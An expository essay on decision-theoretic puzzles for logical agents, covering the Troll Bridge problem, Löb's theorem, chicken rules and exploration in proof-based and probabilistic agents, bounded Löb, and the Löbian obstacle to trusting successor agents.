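It is reasonable for this agent not to cross. PA proves C → □⊥, because by X crossing gives −10, and under the troll's rule that happens only if PA is inconsistent. PA also proves □⊥ → C, because an inconsistent PA would prove C → U = 10 and the agent would cross. Proving that the bridge is safe to cross would therefore require PA to prove its own consistency. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot decide that a risk is small enough to take, and Demski accepts that it has to stay off a bridge like this.

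The dispute is about why the agent stays off the bridge. It is certain that the bridge would blow up, rather than unsure what would happen. In this version of the problem, the certainty does not lower the agent's payoff, because an agent that had proved nothing about crossing would also have stayed off and received 0. The certainty would matter for an agent that could otherwise cross as a calculated risk.

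One commenter thought the reasoning looked perfectly sane when put in ordinary language. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge blows up. Demski granted that this was not obviously wrong, but found it suspicious to judge an action by what taking it would imply about the agent's sanity. Suppose a chess player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. The player gives up a win without finding anything wrong with the move itself.

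The commenter replied that evidence about one's own skill can justify caution. For example, a player whose ability varies from day to day should be wary of a risky plan after just making several bad moves. Demski conceded this and narrowed the complaint to circular cases, in which a move looks bad only because the player expects to follow it with bad moves, and expects those bad moves only because the first one looks bad. It is debatable whether the proof about the bridge is circular in this way. A proof-based agent could never have established that the bridge was safe, which gives it an independent reason to distrust crossing. Demski allowed that this agent might be more like the cautious player than the one reasoning in a circle, and regarded the probabilistic version as the clearer case of a mistake.

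### Does the agent control whether PA is consistent?

An agent's actions cannot change which sentences PA proves. But PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, so an agent that relies on this equivalence treats crossing as a way of making PA inconsistent. Demski reports that some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept this and therefore consider the problem unfair. In his view, whether Troll Bridge counts against their theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think that it controls PA's consistency.

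One reader of the essay defended the agent with an analogy. If someone who reasons in PA saw a ball stop rolling and, at the same moment, continue to roll, PA would be inconsistent. Nobody will ever see this, but that is because it would be inconsistent, and the agent isn't entitled to assume that its logic is consistent. In the same way, if the agent's source code implies that it won't cross, and it crosses, then PA is inconsistent. On this view, people who find the agent's belief absurd are not taking seriously the possibility that their own logic is inconsistent.

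Demski replied that the example conflates two claims. PA proves ¬(A ∧ ¬A) for every sentence A, so an agent that uses PA can rule out the contradictory ball, but it cannot rule out □⊥, which is a sentence about the code numbers of proofs. The agent is therefore certain that the world is consistent and unsure only about PA. The troll's action depends on □⊥, so the ball example does not settle what the agent should expect at the bridge.

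Demski did not claim that this reply refutes the whole defence. He granted that it is not absurd in itself to think that an agent could make PA inconsistent by doing something PA says it won't do. He objected indirectly, arguing that the agent seems to expect the explosion only because it expects it, and that agents that reason this way tend to do badly.

Critics of the agent say that its behaviour depends on whether PA is consistent, and not the reverse. One commenter compared the agent to a man who jumps off a roof if and only if he can prove, falsely, that jumping is wise. Jumping would show that he is insane, but it would not make him insane. Another commenter said that someone who knows the source code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use the same inference when deciding whether to step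 onto the bridge. Demski agreed with this.

The distinction seems right, and it explains why both sides have a defensible position. X is a theorem, and it is a good guide for an observer who has learned that the agent is crossing. If the agent makes a mistake, it is in using X to choose whether to cross.

### Reasoning from effect to cause

Eisenstat traces the trouble to the inference from "the agent takes action 1" to "its proof search must have succeeded" (line 3 of the bridge derivation). The search causes the action, so this inference runs backward from effect to cause. It is logically valid, but it isn't what people usually mean when they ask what would happen if the agent acted differently.

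Causal models have a standard way to prevent such backward steps. In a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows lead from causes to effects, one can work out what would happen if a variable had a different value by first removing the arrows into it. The change then affects only the variable's effects, not its causes. At the troll's bridge, this would mean cutting the link between the proof search and the action. Crossing would then reveal nothing about PA, which could remain consistent, and the bridge would stand. But Eisenstat points out that we don't yet have a good equivalent of this operation for logical facts. PA's theorems follow from one another, but no arrows mark which are causes and which are effects. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested adding such an ordering to the logic and building an agent that rejects any proof that goes causally backward, but only sketched the idea.

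Demski makes a similar diagnosis by comparing the problem with the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that problem, a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency plays the role of the lesion because it causes both the crossing and the explosion. A proof-based agent resembles an evidential one because it evaluates an action by adding "I take this action" to what it knows and seeing what follows, as if it had observed the action rather than chosen it.

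*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) blames the same habit, which it calls the Inferential Theory of counterfactuals. Under this theory, an agent must use ordinary conditionals about an action to compute what would happen if it took that action. This seemingly innocuous requirement turns the provable conditional "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up" into a reason not to cross.

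### Whether everything depends on the default

The agent in the derivation doesn't cross if all its checks fail. A reader of *Troll Bridge* objected that the argument depends on this choice. If the last instruction were "otherwise, cross", crossing would no longer imply that the agent had found a proof. Line 3 would fail, and nothing would follow about the consistency of PA.

How much this matters depends on what the agent checks before it reaches the default. Suppose its program contains a separate instruction not to cross if PA proves ¬C → U = 0. PA proves this directly from the troll's rule, so the agent never reaches the default, and changing it has no effect. The reader also proposed a more general agent that goes through all possible utilities and actions in order, and expected the proof to fail for it. Demski showed that it still works, and the reader agreed. Since staying provably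 gives 0, this agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing gives at least as much, and the argument then continues as before.

For an agent that reaches its default and crosses, Demski changes the troll so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent *or* if the agent crosses by default, which counts as another dumb reason. Demski said he had not checked this variant in detail, but the derivation carries over. Assume □X and C again. If the agent crossed because of a proof, lines 4 to 9 lead to □⊥, and the troll blows up the bridge. If it crossed by default, the troll also blows up the bridge. In both cases U = −10, so PA proves □X → X, and Löb's theorem yields X.

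However, the modified example is less persuasive than the original. An agent that crosses by default without looking at the payoff for staying does cross this bridge, and the troll does blow it up, so the agent's prediction is correct. The agent also doesn't have to treat PA's consistency as something it controls, because the troll now has another reason to blow up the bridge. Demski's more general reply is more convincing. If an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default, its designer needs a way to choose that default in advance for every problem, and Demski doubts that such a way exists.

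### A limit on the length of proofs

The agents so far can find any proof that exists, however long. A real program has to stop searching eventually, and one commenter on *Troll Bridge* argued that this makes it immune to the problem. The commenter considered two meanings of □. If □X means that PA proves X, the agent may not have found the proof, so it might still have a good reason to cross. If □X means that the agent's search finds a proof of X, the search can establish only finitely many sentences, which don't include all the theorems of PA. Löb's theorem is about theories that contain PA, so it supposedly doesn't apply.

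Demski replied that a bounded theorem prover can still prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself, and pointed to Critch for the details. Let □ₖφ be the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof of at most k characters. The sentences that satisfy □ₖ don't have to form a theory, because the argument is carried out in PA, where □ₖφ is an ordinary statement about numbers. The argument works as long as a few particular proofs fit within the limit.

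Critch's theorem, called *Parametric Bounded Löb*, is about a formula p(k) with one free variable, such as "an agent with search limit k gets −10 if it crosses". It places three conditions on the proof system. The system must be able to represent every computable function, to write the number k in about log k symbols, and to introduce abbreviations in the course of a proof. It also uses a function E that measures how much longer a proof becomes when the system verifies it from within. If φ has a proof of k characters, then □ₖφ must have a proof of at most E(k) characters, and the system must be able to prove a corresponding statement about itself. Finally, let f be a computable function that eventually outgrows every constant multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. The theorem says that there is then a threshold k̂ such that

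if PA ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then PA ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k).

Here PA stands for a version of arithmetic that meets the three conditions. The proof follows the ordinary derivation of Löb's theorem while keeping track of proof lengths. It starts with a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Combining a proof of a conditional with a proof of its antecedent adds only a constant number of characters. Applying a general theorem to a particular k adds about log k characters, because the proof must include k written out. For large enough k, the total length is less than f(k), so the assumption about short proofs of p(k) applies, and the derivation ends as usual. Critch developed the theorem to show that programs with limited resources can cooperate by reading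 each other's code.

It also applies to the bridge. Let the agent check every proof of up to k characters, and write Cₖ for "this agent crosses" and Xₖ for "if it crosses, U = −10". Assume □ₖXₖ and Cₖ. As before, the agent must have found a conflicting proof about crossing, so PA proves ¬Cₖ. The next step is simpler than for the unlimited agent, because a program with a search limit always finishes. If the agent crosses, PA can prove this by following the computation from start to end. PA then proves both Cₖ and ¬Cₖ, so the troll blows up the bridge. Hence □ₖXₖ → Xₖ for every k. If E does not grow too fast, the bounded theorem with f(k) = k gives Xₖ for every k above some threshold. The proof for a particular k consists of one fixed argument plus the characters needed to write down k. The agent's limit grows much faster than the length of this proof, so an agent with a large enough limit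 will find it.

This answers the commenter's argument. If □ₖ means "provable within the agent's own limit", the step from a proof to the agent's behaviour is valid, and the bounded theorem replaces the ordinary one.

Eisenstat had already used a search limit to strengthen the case against Garrabrant's conjecture. Suppose that the agent in the original example looks only at proofs of up to n characters. PA still proves that action 1 pays 0, and the proof has length only O(log n). PA now also proves that action 1 pays 10, because the agent's computation can be written out as a proof that it takes action 2, and anything then follows from A = 1. But this second proof must be longer than n characters, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1, which would then have to pay both 0 and 10. The conjecture relies on comparing the lengths of such proofs, and here the intuitively wrong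 conditional has by far the shorter one.

Critch's theorem leaves open how large E is for a particular proof system. Critch thought it reasonable to expect that E(k) would be at most proportional to k in practical theorem provers, and a later version of the theorem assumes this. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replace the assumption with a proof for one system, PA with two extra symbols for actions and an axiom about them. They show that if a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof is at most a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is at most some power of log k, and k eventually exceeds the 16th power of any such length. AI agents wrote most of the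 formal proof, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified all of it.

The argument may apply only when k is very large. Even for a proof of only log₂ k symbols, the 16th power of the length doesn't fall below k until k is around 10³². This power is only an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower, but Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists without calculating it. The argument may therefore not apply to an agent with a small limit. It may also not apply to an agent that examines only some of the proofs within its limit, because the theorem guarantees that a short proof exists, not that a selective search will find it.

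A commenter suggested that an agent could stop thinking before it reached the harmful proof, but this would be hard to use as a deliberate defence. Demski answered that the agent would have to stop very early, because the proof is short. An agent generally needs to think for some time before its conclusions are any good. It would also need a reason to stop at the right point, and if that reason came from the harmful proof itself, it would be too late to stop.

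A limit on the *troll* would make more difference. Suppose it blows up the bridge only if PA has a proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. For any fixed n, PA can prove that there is no such proof, because there are only finitely many candidates to check. An agent with a large enough limit could find this consistency proof, conclude that crossing gives 10, and cross safely. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that a consistency proof of this kind needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. Duclaux and colleagues, who explain this result, say that as far as they know, it is still an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

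## Troll Bridge for an agent that weighs probabilities

In the probabilistic version of the problem, which *Troll Bridge* also covers, the agent still refuses to cross, however small the loss is and however much it trusts its logic. One reader of the essay had blamed the proof-based agent's refusal on excessive caution, and expected an agent with sensible probabilities to cross if it cared enough about reaching the other side. Unlike a proof-based agent, which cannot take calculated risks, such an agent can judge that its logic is probably sound and compare a likely gain with an unlikely loss.

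### The agent and the troll

The agent uses evidential decision theory with a chicken rule stated for probabilities. Its probability function P respects logic, and for now the agent is logically omniscient, so P gives 0 to every sentence that PA refutes. As before, C is the sentence "the agent crosses". The agent follows these instructions:

- If P(C) = 0, cross.
- Otherwise, if P(¬C) = 0, don't cross.
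- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility conditional on taking it. In a tie, don't cross.

The conditions on P(C) and P(¬C) cover the cases in which a conditional expectation would require dividing by zero. If the agent crosses *because* P(C) = 0, which is now the "dumb reason", the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10. If the agent crosses for any other reason, U = 10, and if it stays, U = 0. An agent that crosses because it expects to gain from crossing is therefore safe.

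Let X again be the sentence C → U = −10. Suppose that PA can describe P as well as the agent's program. It can then carry out each of these steps:

1. □X, by assumption.
2. C, by assumption.
3. P(C and U ≠ −10) = 0, from line 1, because PA refutes "C and U ≠ −10".
4. If P(C) > 0, then E[U | C] = −10, from line 3.
5. If P(¬C) > 0, then E[U | ¬C] = 0, by the troll's rule.
6. P(C) = 0, from lines 2, 4 and 5, because otherwise the agent would have stayed.
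7. U = −10, from lines 2 and 6, by the troll's rule.
8. □X → X, from lines 1 to 7, which no longer depends on either assumption.
9. X, from line 8 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent is certain of it. Provided that P gives a positive probability to every sentence PA does not refute, P(C) is above 0 and the chicken rule never applies, for the same reason as in the five-and-ten problem. The agent therefore compares −10 with 0 and does not cross, although the bridge would have held.

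Line 3 uses only the half of respect for logic that gives refuted sentences probability 0. If PA were inconsistent, an agent built on the other half would instead give *every* sentence probability 1. Its chicken rule would not apply, and the formula for conditional expectation would give both actions the same value, so the agent would follow its tie rule. If ties go to staying, the agent doesn't cross, X is trivially true, and the proof still works. If ties go to crossing, the agent crosses without triggering the troll, and line 8 fails. *Troll Bridge* handles agents that cross in a tie by having the troll blow up the bridge after a tie as well.

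Omniscience turns out not to matter much. A reader objected that an uncertain agent needs no proof to cross, since a rule of thumb that gave a 99% chance of +10 would be reason enough. Demski answered that a proof is still a proof for an uncertain agent. Once it finds the proof of X, it becomes certain of X, and the 99% is gone. The derivation asks only what the agent would do after finding such a proof, so its earlier estimate has no effect on lines 1 to 8. (Demski also claims, without giving the proof, that a version of the problem eventually stops a logical inductor, a computable market of beliefs about mathematics, even after many safe crossings.)

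### How bad the odds would have to be

Let q be the probability that the bridge blows up if the agent crosses, and let L be the loss if it does. Crossing has an expected utility of

10(1 − q) − Lq,

which is negative only if q > 10/(10 + L). With the original loss of 10, refusing makes sense if an explosion is more likely than not. *Troll Bridge* also considers a loss of only 0.000001. The threshold is then 10/10.000001, or about 0.9999999. Refusal would make sense only if the chance of a *safe* crossing were below about one in ten million.

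The agent refuses anyway, because it computes q as a conditional probability and always gets 1. Suppose that it gives probability p to the inconsistency of PA. By X and the troll's rule, the agent crosses only if P(C) = 0, which means that PA refutes C. As before, PA then also proves C and is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA refutes everything, including C, so the agent crosses. PA can verify all of this, so it proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. Therefore

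P(explosion | C) = P(C and explosion) / P(C) = p/p = 1.

The result is the same whether p is 0.3 or 10⁻³⁰. Giving the agent more confidence in its logic reduces the probability of an explosion and the probability of crossing by the same factor.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* gives an example with a gain of 1 for crossing safely, a loss of 0.0001 if the bridge blows up, and a prior probability of 0.0001 that it would blow up. An agent that used this prior would value crossing at 0.99989999 and swimming at 0, but the evidential agent swims.

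Demski objects that some choice of utilities should make the risk worth taking while keeping the three outcomes in the same order of preference, but no such choice exists for this agent. Staying off the bridge would be reasonable if the agent assigned a high probability to PA being inconsistent, but this agent stays off even when it assigns an arbitrarily low one.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

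It seems as if the agent could just try the bridge and see. A natural repair is to make it cross occasionally at random, so that it can learn from experience that the bridge is safe. But random exploration is closely related to the chicken rule, and *Troll Bridge* connects the two through a series of small changes:

- Take an action if PA proves that the agent won't take it.
- Take an action if its probability is 0.
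- Take an action if its probability is below some small number ε.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

Testing for probability 0 instead of a proof changes nothing if P respects logic and gives a positive probability to everything PA does not refute. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε extends the test to probabilities so small that dividing by them makes a conditional expectation unreliable. For example, if P(C) is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the probability of "the agent crosses and the bridge holds" becomes an error of 0.1 after the division. With the threshold at ε, the agent does something else whenever it is too confident about what it will do. Random exploration has the same effect, but its randomness comes from outside the agent rather than from the agent's own probabilities.

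The troll can adapt to each of these changes. For the threshold rule, it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because P(C) < ε. Assume □X and C again. If P(C) had been at least ε, the agent would have expected −10 from crossing and stayed. So it crossed because P(C) < ε, and the bridge blows up. PA therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

For random exploration, Demski considers an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly. In each round it explores with a small probability, and exploring means flipping a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the earlier instructions, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose that PA proves X for a particular round and the agent crosses in that round. The agent knew that crossing would give −10 and staying 0, so expected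 gain was not its reason for crossing. Either it was exploring, or PA is inconsistent and P(C) = 0. The bridge blows up in both cases, so PA proves □X → X for that round, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

The agent's experience then reinforces its mistake. It crosses only when it explores, and the bridge explodes every time, so it has only ever seen crossing give −10. The five-and-ten agent was in a similar position, since it took the $10 only when a cosmic ray had damaged it. If ε is 0.01, the agent crosses at random in 0.5% of rounds and averages −0.05 per round. An agent that also crossed whenever it wasn't exploring would average 9.85.

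Exploration also makes an agent take actions that it considers bad, whereas a consistent agent never has to carry out the chicken rule's threat. *Musings on Exploration* objects to exploration mainly for this reason, since an agent that tries everything will eventually try launching a nuclear arsenal. A comment on that essay adds that the analogy between the two rules may fail, because Löb's theorem fails if □φ means "P(φ) ≥ 0.95". One reason is that probabilities of 0.95 for φ and for φ → ψ guarantee only 0.90 for ψ, whereas proofs of φ and φ → ψ always yield a proof of ψ. This doesn't help the agents above, because in their derivations □ still means that a proof exists.

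### Which trolls are fair

*Musings on Exploration* argues that if the troll changes whenever the agent does, there may be no agent that can win. Nearly every method for learning which actions work well has some way of trying unfamiliar ones, and a troll can target it. Some methods try things at random, some overestimate whatever they have not tried, and some add a bonus for the information an action would bring. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll blew up the bridge whenever they thought "I feel like doing something unusual". Such a troll punishes experiments, which learners need to find out what causes what. The essay concludes that the environment is unfair and that nobody should require an agent to do well in it.

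Demski's later essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives two tests for telling a genuine Troll Bridge problem from mere harassment of the agent. The agent's failure must not depend on its starting beliefs, and even when failure is certain, there must seem to be a way out that the agent could take.

The tests exclude the failures of a learner that proves nothing and relies only on past rewards. If the troll punishes exploration, such a learner may never learn to cross, but with a sufficiently optimistic prior it would cross from the start and keep crossing, so its failure depends on its prior. A harsher troll could also punish any crossing that lacks a record of earlier successful crossings. Every learner would then fail, but none could have succeeded, because the only way to build the record is to cross safely. Avoiding the bridge is then the right response, just as it is right to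 avoid a fire that burns you every time.

The agent with a chicken rule passes both tests, since its prior makes no difference and the bridge would hold if it crossed for the expected gain. So does the exploring agent that reasons logically. I think this answers the charge of unfairness for agents that prove X, though not for learners in general. The fact that a troll can defeat an algorithm isn't enough to count against the algorithm.

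The tests also limit what may count as a dumb reason. A reader of *Troll Bridge* proposed that the troll should punish any agent that crosses when crossing is provably bad, and argued that almost every sensible agent would then fail. Demski replied that this definition already assumes an answer to whether an agent should judge its actions by what it can prove about them. Demski thinks a critic should choose a dumb reason to fit the decision theory being tested, and that the theory's supporters should agree the reason looks bad. Crossing because PA has proved a contradiction is a fair choice against a theory that trusts proofs, although some defenders of that theory reject it.

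### A better smoking lesion

Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", a better version of the smoking lesion problem. In the original, evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, which is harmless but is evidence of a lesion. The philosopher David Lewis charged in 1981 that the theory recommends "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think that Lewis used the wrong example, Newcomb's problem, where several rival theories give the same advice. The agent at the bridge fits the charge well, because staying off lets it avoid the news that its logic is inconsistent but does nothing to make its logic consistent.

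*Achilles Heels* describes two standard replies that defenders of evidential decision theory give to the smoking lesion. According to the *tickle defence*, the lesion works by producing an urge to smoke, which an agent can notice before it decides. Once the agent has taken the urge into account, its decision gives no further evidence about the lesion, so it may as well smoke. The *ratification defence* requires an agent to choose an action that it would still endorse after learning that it had chosen it. An agent that knew it would not smoke would conclude that it probably had no lesion and would then prefer to smoke, so it can't endorse abstaining.

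According to the paper, neither the tickle defence nor ratification works when the correlation is perfect, as it is at the bridge, because PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent tries the tickle defence by inspecting its own P(C) and finds it above 0. This would rule out the troll's reason for blowing up the bridge. But PA also proves that the agent crosses only if P(C) = 0, so the agent would now be certain that it was going to stay. Crossing would then have probability 0, and its expected utility would be undefined again. Ratification doesn't help either, because an agent that knew it was staying would still accept X and endorse its choice.

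Demski has defended evidential decision theory against smoking-lesion cases at length elsewhere, and says that those defences do not work here.

### When "only a poor reasoner would do this" is a fair inference

The same question lay behind the dispute in the comments about the chess player who rejects a winning queen move because only poor players put their queen in danger. Demski at first wanted to rule out such reasoning almost entirely. To find out whether a move is mad, a player has to work out its consequences without assuming madness. Otherwise, the move may look mad only because the player avoids it.

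The commenter who had defended the proof-based agent asked for a game in which this kind of reasoning would make such an agent lose. Demski suggested making the troll the opponent and the bridge a strategy, so that the opponent defeats the strategy only if the player adopts it for a dumb reason. This is just Troll Bridge moved to a chessboard, as Demski said, and it gave the commenter no independent example.

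The commenter then described a player whose moves are decided by a vote among three parts of its mind, whose votes have unknown weights. The first part likes moving big pieces, the second plays good chess, and the third wants to win given how the others vote. Moves A and B both lead to a promising gambit, which the first part would ruin if its vote had enough weight. The first part gives B some support and A none, so B winning the vote would be evidence that the first part has a lot of influence and that the gambit will probably fail. The third part is therefore right to vote for A and against B, even though the two moves are equally good on the board.

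Here it is fair to infer the player's weakness from a move, because the player's taste for big pieces doesn't depend on how anyone rates move B. Demski conceded this, and also conceded that the agent's reasoning about the troll's bridge would make sense if the two cases were truly analogous. The only remaining objection was to circular cases.

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to say where such a circle would be. Let p be the prior probability that the agent's logic is inconsistent, in which case it crosses, and let s be the probability that it crosses if its logic is consistent. Then

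P(inconsistent | C) = p / (p + (1 − p)s).

In chess, s corresponds to how often good players make the queen move, which a player can learn from other people's games. At the bridge, s describes the decision that the agent is trying to make. If consistent agents of its kind cross, then s = 1 and crossing is no evidence of inconsistency. The probability of inconsistency stays at p, so crossing is worthwhile when p is small. If they stay, then s = 0, crossing raises the probability of inconsistency to 1 for any p above 0, and the agent is right to stay. Each answer appears to support itself, much as Henkin's sentence seemed equally coherent as a theorem or as an unprovable falsehood. Löb's theorem implies that the agent stays, and this is settled before it weighs any probabilities.

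This supports Demski's view that the probabilistic agent's reasoning is circular, whether or not the proof-based agent's is. The probabilistic agent could have taken the risk, so it has no independent reason to distrust crossing. Even if it had initially thought that crossing was probably a mistake, that would not have justified becoming certain of it.

Demski uses situations like this to test theories about what would happen if an agent acted differently, without claiming that such situations are common. Demski accepts that the problem may be too hard for any theory to pass, so that every reasonable agent remains vulnerable to it. Demski finds this easier to believe than that the agent's prediction is reasonable, or that ordinary uncertainty would prevent the problem from arising.

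## Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

In the troll bridge problem, an agent refuses a good action because of what the action would imply about its own logic. A similar refusal can occur when the action is to build another agent. Suppose that an agent acts only on a proof that its action will achieve its goal, and that it could build a successor with the same goal that follows the same rule. The successor might run on faster hardware, or it might just be the same agent tomorrow. To approve the successor, the agent would need to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Because the two share the same logic, Löb's theorem rules out such a proof if that logic is consistent.

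A reflectively consistent agent approves of its own reasoning and decision rule, so it should also approve of a successor that shares both. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call agents that approve such successors *tiling* agents, because each one approves the next and the same design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be the agent's theory, which contains PA, and let G be the sentence "the goal is achieved". The agent takes an action b only if T proves b → G, where b also stands for the sentence that someone takes this action. The successor follows the same rule with a theory T′, and □′ means provability in T′. Suppose the successor always finds something to do. To approve it, the agent tries to prove G from the assumption that it builds the successor:

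1. The successor takes some action b.
2. □′(b → G), because the successor acts only on such a proof.
3. □′(b → G) → (b → G), because what T′ proves is true.
4. G, from lines 1, 2 and 3.

The difficulty is line 3. If the agent knew which action b the successor would take, it could try to prove b → G itself. But a capable successor is useful because it can make decisions that its builder has not worked out in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle* therefore requires an agent to be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions, so the agent needs line 3 for every possible b.

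If T′ is T, Löb's theorem implies that T proves line 3 for a given b only if it proves b → G. An agent that could prove line 3 for every b could therefore prove that *every* action achieves the goal, including actions that would prevent it. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. Giving the successor a stronger theory doesn't help. If T′ includes T, it proves everything T proves, so an agent that could establish that everything T′ proves is true could do the same for T.

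The agent would have the same difficulty with keeping itself running overnight, if that meant relying on whatever it proves by tomorrow. Its refusal to trust the successor is not due to doubts about the successor's goals or competence.

### A chain of weaker theories

The agent can approve a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ and all the sentences "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T₅ has line 3 for a successor that uses T₄, so it can approve that successor. The successor can then approve one that uses T₃, and so on. The chain ends after five successors because the agent that uses T₀ can't approve another agent that reasons in PA. Each successor can prove less than its builder. For example, T₁ proves that PA is consistent, but T₀ does not.

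Starting with a stronger theory makes the chain longer but still finite. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its *proof-theoretic ordinal*, and no sequence of ordinals decreases forever. If every successor is weaker by this measure, some successor has to be the last. This is awkward for a theory of self-improvement, because each agent could have better hardware than its builder but would have to reason in a weaker logic.

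### An infinite chain and a button nobody presses

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories S₀, S₁, S₂, ... in which each Sₙ proves that everything Sₙ₊₁ proves is true. To construct it, let ψ(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", where ZFC is the standard theory of sets. Sₙ is PA with the added assumption that if ψ(n) holds, then whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true. PA can verify ψ(n) by calculation for any particular n, so Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is sound. But PA can't prove the general statement that ψ(n) holds for every n, since that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. Without this general statement, the Löbian argument for a contradiction fails.

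These theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they are not sound. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that in any infinite sequence of theories that extend PA and prove each other sound in this way, the theories have only *nonstandard models*. These are structures that satisfy the axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). So none of the theories describes the ordinary natural numbers correctly.

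The procrastination paradox shows what this does to an agent. There is one agent for each time step 0, 1, 2 and so on, and agent n reasons in Sₙ. Each agent can press a button, and it gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Every agent follows the same rule: if it can prove that a later agent will press, it doesn't press, and otherwise it does. Let Lₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses". Sₙ proves each of these lines:

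1. If agent n+1 presses, then Lₙ.
2. If agent n+1 does not press, then Sₙ₊₁ proves Lₙ₊₁, by the agent's rule.
3. If Sₙ₊₁ proves Lₙ₊₁, then Lₙ₊₁, because Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is sound.
4. If Lₙ₊₁, then Lₙ, because an agent after n+1 is also after n.
5. Lₙ, because it follows whether or not agent n+1 presses.

Agent n finds this proof and doesn't press the button. Every other agent does the same, so nobody ever presses it, and Lₙ is false. This also shows that Sₙ is unsound. The theory can still be consistent, because no finite amount of waiting refutes the claim that someone will press the button later. In a nonstandard model, someone does press it, but at a nonstandard time that comes after every ordinary one.

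A reader of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objected that the reasoning contains an induction step but no base case. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, the button does get pressed. The reader also doubted that such endless buck-passing could happen in real life. The objection is correct about finite chains, since the last agent can't prove that anyone will press after it. But line 5 is a valid conclusion from the axioms of Sₙ, so the mistake must be in the axioms themselves. Replacing them with a countdown brings back a chain that ends. (Agents that lose utility by waiting would also avoid the trap, because pressing now would then be better than having someone press later.)

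### Trusting the successor a little less

The 2013 report also describes *parametric polymorphism*, Fallenstein's technique for letting every agent use the same theory. The theory extends PA with a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. Under the new axioms, if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. The agent can't conclude that what its successor proved about κ is true of κ, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

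This theory is sound whatever the value of κ. If κ = 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If all the theorems are true when κ = n, then the new axioms, and therefore all the theorems, are true when κ = n + 1.

Now suppose that each agent acts only if it has proved that the world will be safe during the present step and the next κ steps. Its successor, one step later, will have proved the same about its own present step and the κ steps after it. The agent can rely on this proof only for the successor's present step and the κ − 1 steps after it. These are the κ steps that follow the agent's own present step, so the agent only has to establish safety for the present step itself. (If κ = 0, the present step is all it needs to cover.) It can therefore approve a successor with the same theory, which can approve another, and so on forever.

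This limits the agent to goals that it can divide into finite periods, but the agent avoids the procrastination paradox. "A later agent will press within κ steps" is false when κ = 0, so the theory doesn't prove it, and an agent that waits only if it has such a proof presses the button itself.

In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein instead keeps the infinite chain and weakens what each agent believes about the next. The theories are built like the Sₙ, except that the added axiom is only that if ψ(n) holds, the next theory is *consistent*. If ZFC is consistent, these theories are sound.

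Consistency is enough when the goal is a Π₁ sentence, which states that every number passes some mechanical check. "The world is never destroyed" has this form if a bounded computation can determine whether the world has been destroyed by a given time. If the successor's theory proved a false sentence of this form, PA could verify a specific counterexample, and the theory would contradict itself. A consistent theory therefore proves only true sentences of this form. "Someone eventually presses the button" has the opposite form. No single time at which the button remains unpressed refutes it, and a consistent theory can prove it even when it is false. These agents can therefore trust their successors to avoid a disaster, but not to do something that has no deadline.

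The proof that Fallenstein's theories are consistent starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. There is then a smallest n that codes a contradiction, and the nth theory is just PA. Each earlier theory is PA plus the statement that the next theory is consistent. ZFC can prove that every theory in this finite sequence is consistent. ZFC therefore proves that either ZFC or the first theory is consistent. If the first theory were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot do this if it is consistent, so the first theory is consistent if ZFC is.

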